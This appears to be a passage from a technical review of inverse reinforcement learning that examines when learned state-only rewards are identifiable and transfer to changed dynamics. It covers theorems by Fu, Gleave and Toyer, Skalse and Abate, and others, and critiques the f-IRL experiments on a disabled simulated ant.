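The problem arises because the shaped reward is tied to the button. If it instead gives 1 for arriving at A, the agent presses b after the swap and does well. Gleave and Toyer prove more generally that a shaped reward that depends on the actual next state has the same soft-optimal policy as the original reward under all dynamics.

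### Two theorems about state-only rewards

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. They state two theorems for the case where the true reward is state-only:

- **Theorem 5.1.** If the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is disentangled for all dynamics.
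- **Theorem 5.2.** A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

Ni and colleagues rest their case for transfer on these theorems, since f-IRL learns a state-only reward.

Theorem 5.2 is too strong as stated. By Gleave and Toyer's result, a shaped reward that depends on the next state is disentangled for all dynamics, but it isn't state-only. The theorem does hold for rewards on state-action pairs, which the button example uses. A short proof uses dynamics in which the buttons make no difference. A state-only reward then leads to a uniform policy, and r′(s, a) does the same only if it is equal for all actions in each state.

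Theorem 5.1 is the relevant one for f-IRL, and it depends on the dynamics being decomposable. Two states are linked if a single state, possibly one of the two, can reach both in one step. Linking is also transitive, so if u is linked to v and v to w, then u is linked to w. The dynamics are decomposable if every pair of states is linked.

The proof is short for deterministic transitions. This version follows Gleave and Toyer, who assign the reward r(s) when the agent leaves s instead of when it arrives. The conclusion is the same either way.

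1. Suppose r and r′ are state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy. The policy depends on Q(s, a) − V(s), so this difference must be the same for both rewards.
2. Let s′ be the state that action a leads to. Then Q(s, a) = r(s) + γV(s′), and likewise for r′. Writing f(s) for V(s) − V′(s) gives r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s).
3. The left side does not depend on the action, so f must have the same value at every state that can follow s.
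4. Linked states therefore have equal values of f. If all states are linked, f is a constant c, and r′(s) = r(s) − (1 − γ)c.

The two rewards differ only by a constant, which changes no optimal policy in a task without early endings.

A two-state cycle, in which A always leads to B and B to A, is not decomposable because no state leads to both. It would be decomposable if the agent could also stay in either state. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments are decomposable, but Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard MuJoCo and Atari tasks are.

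AIRL needs an extra shaping term to use the theorem. Its discriminator can only converge to log π(a | s), which depends on the action, so Fu and colleagues write f as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is the reward to keep and h absorbs the shaping. Under the same conditions, and at a perfect optimum, g equals the true reward plus a constant. f-IRL trains a policy directly on its reward, so it doesn't need h.

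On the two-by-two board from the first section, cells A, B and G are all linked, because pushing against a wall keeps the robot where it is. No press leads back to the starting cell S, so runs on that board give no information about its reward. If a wall is added between S and A, pressing "up" leaves the robot in S. If the reward network happens to output 2 there, against 1 on G and 0 on A and B, the new policy will mostly push against the wall for the whole run. Kang accounts for such cases by requiring every state to be the successor of some state.

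### From state marginals to policies

The theorems assume that the learner has recovered the expert's policy. f-IRL matches only the state marginal, and two different policies can have the same state marginal. The following original argument shows that matching the marginal is enough to recover the policy when the expert is itself soft-optimal for some state-only reward and α is known.

Let r and r′ be two state-only rewards whose soft-optimal policies, π and π′, give the same expected visit counts. The expected total of r is the same under both policies, since it is the sum of visit counts times rewards. But π maximises expected reward plus α times entropy, so π′ can't have more entropy than π. The same argument with r′ shows that π can't have more entropy than π′. Their entropies are therefore equal, and π′ is also optimal for r. The soft-optimal policy is unique in every state the agent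 can reach, so π and π′ agree there.

The argument is close to the usual derivation of MaxEnt IRL, which Gleave and Toyer present as finding the most random policy whose average feature counts match the expert's. The argument also holds when transitions and starting states are random. Therefore, if the learner matches the expert's state marginals exactly, it recovers the expert's policy, whichever f-divergence it uses.

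With deterministic transitions and a fixed start, the probability of a run is proportional to exp(R(τ)/α), so two rewards give the same distribution over runs exactly when their totals differ by the same amount on every feasible run. Expected visit counts determine the reward up to adding a function whose sum is the same on every feasible run. These functions form the null space of the visit-count covariance matrix C.

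A constant is always such a function. It is the only one if every two states are connected by a chain in which neighboring states share a predecessor that the agent can reach just before the last step. If u and v share such a predecessor, two runs can be identical until the last step, when one moves to u and the other to v. The function must then have the same value at u and v, and following the chains shows that it has the same value at all states.

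Sometimes a fixed run length identifies more than the links do. In the earlier two-press example with runs aa, ab and bc, nothing links c to the other states, because b leads only to c. But if the three runs have equal totals, 2d(a) = d(a) + d(b) = d(b) + d(c), then d(a) = d(b) = d(c).

The assumption about the expert matters because, without it, a robot can match the expert's state marginal and still behave differently. Suppose an expert on the two-by-two board always spends exactly two steps in A and then two in G. No state-only reward makes a soft-optimal robot behave this way. With α = 1, a very low reward on B and a reward on A that is 0.107 higher than on G, a robot matches the expert's state marginal almost perfectly, so the divergence is practically zero. But it spends one step in A in 45% of its runs, two in 25% and three in 14%, and it never reaches G in the other 16%.

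Not knowing the temperature α is less serious, because a wrong value only rescales the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong temperature is the only error in the soft-optimal model that always preserves the learned reward's ranking of policies.

### A checkerboard

In a larger grid, coloured like a checkerboard, every action moves the robot to a neighbouring cell. It can't stay put, and moves off the edge are not available. Gleave and Toyer use this grid as an example of dynamics that are not decomposable. Neighbouring cells always have different colours, so only cells of the same colour are linked.

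Every ten-step run visits five white cells and five black ones, so adding 5 to the reward of each white cell and subtracting 5 from each black one changes no run's total. The soft-optimal policy stays the same, and so do its state marginal and its divergence from the expert. Discounting doesn't remove this ambiguity, because the colours alternate in the same order on every run from a given start, and the totals of those runs all shift by the same amount.

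If the robot also has a "stay" action, it can collect 50 from the added pattern alone by waiting on a white cell for all ten steps. Suppose the robot starts on a white cell and the true reward is 1 per step on a white goal cell four moves away. Going to the goal and staying there earns 7 under the true reward and 37 under the altered reward. Standing still at the start earns 50 under the altered reward, so the robot does better by that measure even though it earns nothing under the true reward.

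With one reward per cell, f-IRL would not learn a reward pattern whose total is the same on every sampled run, because that total has no covariance with anything. If all the rewards start at zero, the updates never add the pattern. A neural network shares its parameters between cells, so an update made for other reasons can add some of it.

Leaving the pattern out is also a mistake if the expert prefers white cells. This preference doesn't affect the expert's behaviour on the original grid, so no number of demonstrations there could reveal it. An agent trained on the learned reward would then fail to wait on white cells when it could.

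### When transitions are random

Fu and colleagues also state Theorem 5.1 for random transitions, but their proof has a gap. With random transitions, the third step of the argument shows only that the expected value of f at the next state is the same for all actions. They conclude that f is equal at all possible next states, which doesn't follow.

Suppose there are three states, X, Y and Z. In each of them, one action leads to X or Y with equal chance and the other leads to Z. Raising the reward of X by 1 and lowering that of Y by 1 doesn't change the average value of the first action, so the policy stays the same. The expert can't choose between X and Y, so its behaviour reveals only their average reward. If the true rewards are 0 on X and 1 on Y, the learned ones could be 1 and 0, and an agent with a separate action for each would prefer the wrong state.

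Kang gives the missing condition, called completeness. It requires a function of the state to be constant if, in every state, its expected value at the next state is the same for all actions. The example fails this condition because the function with values 1, −1 and 0 on X, Y and Z is not constant, but its expected next value is 0 for both buttons.

Many random environments satisfy completeness. Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in problems with 16 states, four actions and random transition probabilities. Each state in these problems gives three equations for f, making 48 equations for 16 unknown values, so probably only constant functions satisfy them all.

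Kang lists four restrictions behind AIRL's result: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, links that connect and cover all the states, and an exactly attained optimum. If any one of them fails, the ambiguity can return. For f-IRL, the last restriction becomes an exact match of state marginals. A soft-optimal learner can reach that match only if some available reward produces the expert's marginal.

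Kang prefers a method from economics that assumes the researcher already knows the reward of one action in each state. The method then identifies the rewards of the other actions without any conditions on links. It is no use for a state-only reward, because all actions in a state have the same reward, so the researcher would already have to know the whole reward.

### A proposed replacement for decomposability

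In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a different condition, which they consider easier to meet. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, and let I be the identity matrix. The condition is that the rank of P − I, which is its number of linearly independent rows, equals the number of states minus one.

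The two-state cycle satisfies the condition, since its matrix P − I has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and therefore rank 1. But the agent never has a choice, so every reward fits its behaviour. A reward of 1 on A and 0 on B fits as well as the reverse. If the agent later gained the ability to stay in a state, it would stay in A under the first reward and in B under the second.

The derivation has two errors. First, Zhang and colleagues average the equation for f over the expert's actions, which drops the requirement that it hold for each action. Second, they show that, with γ close to 1, f is nearly constant if the reward difference is zero, but they need to show that the reward difference itself must be constant.

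They also offer an example meant to show that decomposability is not enough. From a middle state, the agent either stays or moves to one of two outer states, which it never leaves. Each of the three outcomes has probability 1/3. The rank is 1 instead of the required 2. But if each outcome has its own action, the expert's choices in the middle state identify the reward up to a constant. If the outcomes are random, the example instead illustrates the gap in Theorem 5.1.

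| Dynamics | All states linked | Rank condition holds | Reward identified up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state cycle | No | Yes | No |
| Checkerboard without "stay" | No | Yes | No |
| Middle state with a button for each outcome | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three cases, decomposability gives the right answer and the rank condition gives the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues' second theorem is that AIRL can't recover a disentangled reward if it trains its policy with soft actor-critic. The learned reward then contains an extra term that depends on the expert's policy, because Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert maximises reward alone while the learner also gets an entropy bonus. If both get the bonus at the same temperature, the term cancels, so the theorem isn't an objection to f-IRL with a soft-optimal expert.

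### An impossibility theorem and its scope

Skalse and Abate prove a much more pessimistic result for rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. If an agent's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each action, then no amount of behaviour observed under one set of dynamics can guarantee that the inferred reward works under another, however similar the dynamics are.

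Suppose an action always leads to X in the first environment but leads to Y one time in a million in the second. The demonstrations don't constrain the reward for the transition to Y, so it could be large enough to dominate every decision in the second environment. Two rewards can therefore both fit the demonstrations and disagree as much as possible about which policies are better in the second environment.

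Skalse and Abate note that this theorem does not apply if the true reward and the learned reward both ignore the next state. A reward r(s) received on leaving s ignores the next state. A reward received on arrival, as in f-IRL, depends on the next state, but the reward for reaching Y must be the same however the agent got there. If the dynamics are also deterministic and decomposable, the proof above shows that the reward of every state is determined up to a constant. So the impossibility theorem does not rule out transfer for state-only rewards.

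Transfer may still fail. In both the checkerboard and the example with X, Y and Z, two state-only rewards fit the same behaviour but disagree under new dynamics. Restricting the reward to states also relies on the true reward being state-only, which the designer has to know in advance. If the expert also cares about saving fuel, for example, a state-only reward may have to credit certain states for savings that came from the actions, and those credits may be wrong for another robot.

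A companion theorem shows that a reward known only up to shaping can't be guaranteed to work for an agent with a different discount factor, unless actions have no effect on the next state. State-only rewards with deterministic, decomposable dynamics avoid this problem too, because the reward is then known up to a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change the optimal policy at any discount factor.

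### Approximate matches and several experts

All these results assume that the learner matches the expert exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how badly a reward can transfer when the match is almost exact.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two buttons. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and γ = 0.9. In the first expert's environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whichever button the expert presses. A second expert has the same reward, but in its environment that probability is 0.25, plus a small β if the expert presses the first button in state 0.

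If the learner recovers the true reward with its sign reversed, that reward still fits the first expert perfectly, since any state-only reward does, and it fits the second almost perfectly. With β = 0.01 and α = 1, the second expert presses the first button in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. It would take about 50,000 recorded presses for this gap to reach two standard errors. In principle, the second expert's exact policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant, but no realistic number of demonstrations would be enough to do so.

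The reversed reward does badly in a new environment where the buttons matter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81 when one button keeps the agent in state 0 and the other moves it to state 1 permanently. The best policy there has a value of about 16.2, including the entropy bonus, while an agent trained on the reversed reward gets about 11.4 because it tries to stay in state 0.

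The shaping terms for each environment form a flat surface in the space of rewards on state-action pairs. Observing one expert narrows the reward down to such a surface. Observing a second expert with the same reward but different dynamics narrows it down to the intersection of two surfaces. If the surfaces share only the constants, the reward is determined up to a constant. But if they are almost parallel, a small error in either one moves the intersection a long way.

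The angles between the surfaces, called principal angles, capture this. The smallest is always zero because constants lie in both surfaces, so the second one matters. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε̂ / ( ησ sin²(θ₂ / 2) ),

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large.

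However, the constants are very large. For the usual entropy bonus, the bound contains the factors exp(2R / (α(1 − γ))) and |A|^(2 + 1/(1 − γ)), where R is the largest possible reward. With R = α = 1, two actions and γ = 0.9, their product is about 2 × 10¹². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the bound covers the worst case and may be far from tight. They also tested two experts in a grid world with wind from a different direction for each. Stronger wind increased the angle and improved transfer, as the theory predicts.

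They also give a guarantee for a single expert, the usual case for f-IRL. The learned reward transfers approximately to dynamics close to the original ones, with an error that grows with the largest principal angle between the two environments. The result covers all rewards on state-action pairs. They leave smaller classes, such as state-only rewards, to future work.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

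If demonstrations in one environment can't identify the reward, the learner can request them in another. On the checkerboard, a few demonstrations with a "stay" action would show whether the expert likes white cells. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for choosing the environment from a fixed set.

The method measures how much the soft-optimal policy in each environment would change if the reward changed in a given direction. With deterministic transitions, a fixed start and one reward per state, this measure is the visit-count covariance matrix C divided by α. A direction for which the measure is zero, such as the checkerboard pattern, can't be learned in that environment. After a warm-up through each environment in turn, the method selects the environment where a demonstration would add the most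 information to what has already been collected.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst loss over the available environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate does not depend on how many environments there are, although the length of the warm-up does. For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for reward differences that matter there but can't be detected in any of the available environments. More demonstrations in the same environments can't reduce that term.

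In tests on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals, the method without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as visiting the mazes in rotation did with 100. The version with the warm-up, which the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

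The theory requires a finite set of states, a reward that is linear in known features, and a known temperature. The required warm-up length also depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up. They recorded both states and actions in their experiments, but the estimate uses only the demonstrations' average feature totals. With one feature per state, those totals are visit counts, so the same approach could work from states alone. Nobody appears to have combined it with f-IRL.

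## Transfer to changed dynamics in experiments

Under the conditions in the last section, a state-only reward transfers to any dynamics. Nobody has confirmed those conditions for a walking robot, so the evidence has to come from experiments. The standard approach is to run the retraining test described earlier, but in a changed environment. Fu and colleagues introduced two such tests with AIRL, and Ni and colleagues reused one of them for f-IRL.

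### The moving wall and the disabled ant

In the first test, a point agent moves through a small maze to a goal. During training, a wall forces it to go around on the left. In the changed maze, the only way around is on the right, so an agent that repeats its old route hits the wall.

In the second test, a simulated four-legged ant learns to run forward. The experimenters then disable and shrink its two front legs. The healthy ant travels with its body sideways, but the disabled one has to face forward and crawl with its hind legs.

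Fu and colleagues tested AIRL and GAN-GCL, a related method whose discriminator classifies whole trajectories, each with a reward on state-action pairs and with a state-only reward. For GAIL, they ran the trained policy on the changed task without retraining it. They averaged results over five runs and trained the policies with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

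Only AIRL with a state-only reward passed both tests. In the maze, its new policies consistently reached the goal, while the state-action rewards led the agent back along the blocked route. On the disabled ant, it scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward. None of the other methods made the ant move forward. GAIL's policy was nearly optimal on the healthy ant but scored −58.8 on the disabled one.

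The two versions of AIRL used the same algorithm and tasks, so the contrast between them is good evidence for restricting the reward to states. A test on small random problems gave the same result. After the transition probabilities changed, the state-only reward still produced an optimal policy, while the state-action reward produced a policy only slightly better than random choice.

A state-only reward is not enough for transfer, though. GAN-GCL scored −43.4 on the disabled ant with a state-only reward and −44.8 with a state-action reward. Fu and colleagues report that GAN-GCL learned poorly even in the original tasks, and a reward that doesn't explain the expert's behavior there is of little use under changed dynamics.

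Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the dynamics stay the same. On the ordinary HalfCheetah task, AIRL scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a state-action reward, compared with 1,811 for the expert. A drop this large isn't inevitable, since f-IRL reached 94% of its expert's return on HalfCheetah with a state-only reward in the 2020 benchmark.

### f-IRL's result on the ant

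Ni and colleagues took the ant from the AIRL code and trained a forward-running expert with soft actor-critic. They learned rewards from its demonstrations with f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL, then trained new policies on the disabled ant. Their main table mixes these new results with older ones:

| Source of the policy | Return on the disabled ant | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 | Same as in the AIRL paper |
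| MaxEnt IRL reward | 145.5 | New experiment |
| f-IRL reward | 141.1 | New experiment |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 | Copied from the AIRL paper |
| GAIL policy, not retrained | −29.9 | GAIL's maze score in the AIRL paper |

The f-IRL policy crawled forward, using the disabled legs as supports. The reward therefore transferred, at least in part, to a body it had not been learned on.

Only MaxEnt IRL used the same network structure and training settings as f-IRL, so it is the only like-for-like comparison. MaxEnt IRL scored about 4 points higher, but Ni and colleagues report no spread for either figure, so the results are best treated as a tie. As with retraining on an unchanged robot, the experiment supports learning a reward but gives no reason to prefer f-IRL's method of learning one.

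The GAIL figure of −29.9 appears to be a copying error. In the AIRL paper, that is GAIL's score in the maze, and its score on the ant is −58.8. Correcting the figure widens the gap between GAIL and the other methods. But the gap is weak evidence of how well GAIL's discriminator works as a reward, because GAIL's policy, unlike the others, was not trained on the disabled ant.

Ni and colleagues copied the published AIRL score because they could not reproduce it when they ran AIRL themselves. The published result used TRPO, while the f-IRL result used soft actor-critic. Ni and colleagues also say they do not know how many demonstrations AIRL used. f-IRL's 11-point lead over AIRL could come from any of these differences.

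The score for the true reward was probably copied too, since it matches the one in the AIRL paper to the decimal. If so, it was achieved with TRPO, and soft actor-critic might have scored much higher on the same reward. On HalfCheetah, the TRPO expert in the AIRL paper earned 1,811, while the soft actor-critic expert in the f-IRL paper earned about 12,400.

At face value, f-IRL's policy earned 45% of the return available on the disabled ant. New policies trained on f-IRL rewards for the healthy ant earned 82% of the expert's return. Training a policy on the true reward with soft actor-critic would have shown how much of the shortfall comes from the learned reward and how much from the difficulty of crawling on two legs.

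The number of demonstrations is also unclear. The experiment's description gives 16, but a later appendix gives 32 for the main result.

That appendix also reports a much higher f-IRL return of 232.5, or 74% of the true-reward figure, from the best seed with up to 50 demonstrations. Ni and colleagues conclude that f-IRL beats the other methods by a large margin when given more demonstrations, but the MaxEnt IRL return reported for comparison is still 145.5. There is no sign that MaxEnt IRL also received the extra demonstrations or that its result came from its best seed.

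Picking the best seed could explain the whole increase. If the returns of three seeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 141 and a standard deviation of 108, the best of the three would average about 232 without any additional data. The paper doesn't give the number of seeds or the spread of their returns for this test, so readers can't separate the effect of the demonstrations from luck.

Each table has one entry for f-IRL, with no separate scores for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon. The tables don't show whether that entry is an average over the three or the result of one. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about which divergence gives the most transferable reward.

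### Why a reward can fail on a new body

The theorems treat the reward of each state as a separate number, which the expert's behaviour can determine. A robot has a continuous range of states, and a neural network estimates the rewards of states between and beyond those it was trained on. A robot with a new body may spend most of its time in states that the old one never visited.

Suppose, for example, that the ant's learned reward includes a small bonus for keeping its body sideways. The bonus barely affects the behaviour of the healthy ant, which travels sideways anyway, but it discourages the disabled ant from making the turn it needs to crawl.

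Features that always occur together cause a similar problem. Suppose that on the healthy ant the front legs swing at a speed w that always equals the running speed v. Then v, w and their average are equally good rewards in every demonstrated state. On the disabled ant w is zero, so using w as the reward gives nothing for moving forward, and using the average gives half as much as v. Halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the temperature, so even the average would give a more random policy than v would.

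The training settings may favour such a split, because Ni and colleagues use weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the network's weights. If the reward is a·v + b·w with a + b fixed, the penalty is smallest when a and b are equal. A neural network is more complicated, but the same pressure exists.

Far outside the training data, the output of the kind of network used for f-IRL changes linearly in any given direction. The reward can therefore rise until it reaches the output limit of 10, even in useless states. The learner's own runs can correct such errors during training. Nothing corrects them once the reward is frozen and transferred to a new body, so the new policy may settle in one of these states.

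A learned reward can also lose information about states the learner visited early in training. Fu and colleagues observe that the reward tends to explain behaviour only near the current policy, which makes it hard to train a policy from scratch on that reward. To reduce this problem, they include samples from the previous 20 rounds when training the discriminator. f-IRL estimates each reward gradient from runs of the current policy and the expert.

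AIRL's reward term was also simpler than f-IRL's. In the robot experiments it was a linear function of the state, and only the shaping term used a neural network. A linear function can't have a local peak at a strange posture. It may suit a task where the true reward is mostly forward speed, but it would suit a more complicated reward less well.

The transfer theorem requires the true reward to be state-only, but the standard Ant reward also penalizes large motor commands. Neither paper gives the reward formula for the modified ant. The methods that failed to move the ant had negative scores, which is consistent with such a penalty, since an ant that stood still would score zero under a pure speed reward. However, an ant that drifted backwards would score below zero even without the penalty.

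If the true reward includes a penalty for effort, the learned state-only reward can mislead the new policy, as in the earlier example of an expert that saves fuel. Suppose running earns 1 per step, minus an effort penalty of 0.4 for the healthy ant, and resting earns 0. A state-only reward could reproduce the healthy ant's running by giving 0.6 to the running states. If the penalty at the same speed is 1.3 for the disabled ant, running is worth −0.3 and it should rest, but the learned reward still gives 0.6 for running.

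Learning the reward at the wrong temperature only rescales it, and training the new policy at the same temperature cancels the error. The error remains if the temperature changes between the two stages. Suppose an expert presses the left of two buttons 80% of the time and f-IRL learns the reward at temperature α = 0.2. The left button's reward is then 0.28 higher than the right button's. A new policy trained on this reward at α = 1 presses left only 57% of the time, and one trained at α = 0.05 presses left 99.6% of the time.

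Ni and colleagues used a temperature of α = 0.2 to learn the rewards but don't separately state the value for the disabled ant. Some versions of soft actor-critic adjust α automatically to keep the policy's entropy near a target. The size of the reward then hardly matters, but the policy may be more or less random than the expert would be in the new environment.

### When the old policy still works

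The old policy failed completely on the disabled ant, so training on even a rough reward could improve on it. A milder change is a harder test, because a policy trained on the learned reward must beat an old policy that still works fairly well.

Shehab and colleagues tested transfer to changed dynamics on a five-by-five grid. The agent's rewards for two cells, home and water, drift over a run of 50 steps. They learned rewards in an open grid, then used them to train new policies in two other grids, one with added walls and one with sticky cells that usually hold the agent in place.

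The score is the log-likelihood that each policy assigns to the behaviour of an agent following the true reward, so higher is better. The values appear to be averages per action, in which case choosing at random among the five actions would score −1.61.

| Policy | Added walls | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Trained on the reward from the new method | −1.252 | −1.244 |
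| Old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Trained on the dynamic IRL reward, state-only | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Trained on the MaxEnt IRL reward, state-only | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The two state-only baselines did worse than the unchanged policy in three of the four comparisons. The restriction to states can't be the cause, because the true reward depends only on the state and the time. MaxEnt IRL learned one reward for the whole run, although the expert's preferences changed. Dynamic IRL allows for changing preferences but recovered noisier versions of the home and water rewards. f-IRL would have the same problem as MaxEnt IRL, because its reward is also fixed over time.

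Villin and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale in November 2026. Besides the mazes described earlier, they generated random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a set of ten training dynamics and was then tested on 1,000 unseen ones. The table gives each method's worst loss on the unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the uniform sets, the ten training dynamics differ from one another to a similar degree. In the mixed sets, some are close together and others are isolated.

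| Method | Uniform sets | Mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice of dynamics, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| All ten dynamics in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One training dynamics, inverse reinforcement learning | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One training dynamics, behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One training dynamics, GAIL | 26.62 | 96.06 |

A reward learned from demonstrations in a single environment transferred worse than a copied policy. In the uniform sets, taking demonstrations from several environments in simple rotation cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15. Choosing the environments actively added little there but helped considerably in the mixed sets.

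f-IRL also learns from a single environment, but these results don't apply to it directly. The rewards in this experiment depend on both state and action, so they are more open to potential shaping than state-only rewards would be. The experiment did not include state-only rewards or f-IRL.

The GAIL row helps fill a gap in the f-IRL paper, which never trained new policies for the benchmark robots on a GAIL discriminator. According to the evaluation procedure, only behaviour cloning and one other imitation method were tested with an unchanged policy, so GAIL's losses should come from policies retrained on its discriminator. These losses were the largest in both columns, as one would expect if a discriminator is a poor reward to reuse.

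### Adding a few states from the new environment

Some recent work no longer relies on the reward alone to handle unfamiliar states. In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) gave the learner a sample of expert states from the changed environment, which they call anchors. Their June 2026 tests extended the disabled-ant task to many combinations of working legs and directions of travel. They used complete demonstrations without actions from 44 combinations, and used 12 others as targets. Each target combined a set of working legs and a direction that the learner had seen separately but never together.

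ConTraIRL uses two networks, one to represent the dynamics and one to represent the goal. Training pulls together the dynamics representations of expert states that share the same working legs, whatever the direction, and the goal representations of those that share a goal, whatever the body. The reward for a state is the similarity of its dynamics representation to the expert average for those legs, plus the similarity of its goal representation to the expert average for that goal. The dynamics are therefore an input to the reward, whereas f-IRL is meant to learn a single reward that suits every body.

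The learner received a random 20% of the states from one expert run in each target. The table gives the returns there as shares of the expert's:

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Successor feature matching | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| AIRL variant, state-only | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| TraIRL | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

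Successor feature matching, by Jain and colleagues, does not produce a reward. TraIRL learns one shared representation for all the environments. When only the dynamics changed and the goal stayed the same, TraIRL did as well as ConTraIRL, with both scoring between 0.96 and 0.98. TraIRL's poor scores in the table therefore seem to come from the new combinations, not from the disabled joints alone.

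These scores are much higher than the 41% to 46% that AIRL, f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL reached on the original disabled ant, but the tests differ. Gui and colleagues also kept training the reward in the target environment, using the learner's own runs. The learner received information about which joints worked, what the goal was, and which of 20 stages of the movement each state belonged to.

The anchors were essential. On HalfCheetah, returns fell sharply as their number decreased:

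| Share of one target run provided | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTraIRL | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Successor feature matching | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TraIRL | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Gui and colleagues explain that a new combination may produce states that the other demonstrations don't cover, so those demonstrations can't show how to reward those states. This is the extrapolation problem again, in a setting with many more training environments than f-IRL had.

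The last column is still not a clean test of a frozen reward. Without anchors, ConTraIRL's training uses states from the target environment only as examples of the learner's behaviour, which it pushes away from the expert's. This could lower the reward of good and bad target states alike. The test did not include the state-only AIRL variant, so it is unclear how well that variant would do without anchors.

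ConTraIRL also led on a simulated robot arm that feeds a person, gives them a drink or scratches an itch while avoiding a pillar. On new combinations of task and pillar position, it succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 31% for successor feature matching. Its lead in return was smaller, at 0.70 against 0.61.

Neither set of tests included f-IRL, although it can already use anchors as data. A random fifth of the states in a run gives a reasonable sample of that run's state marginal. With such a sample, one could run f-IRL in the new environment and match those states directly, without transferring a reward. A comparison with that approach would show how much the demonstrations from the other environments add.
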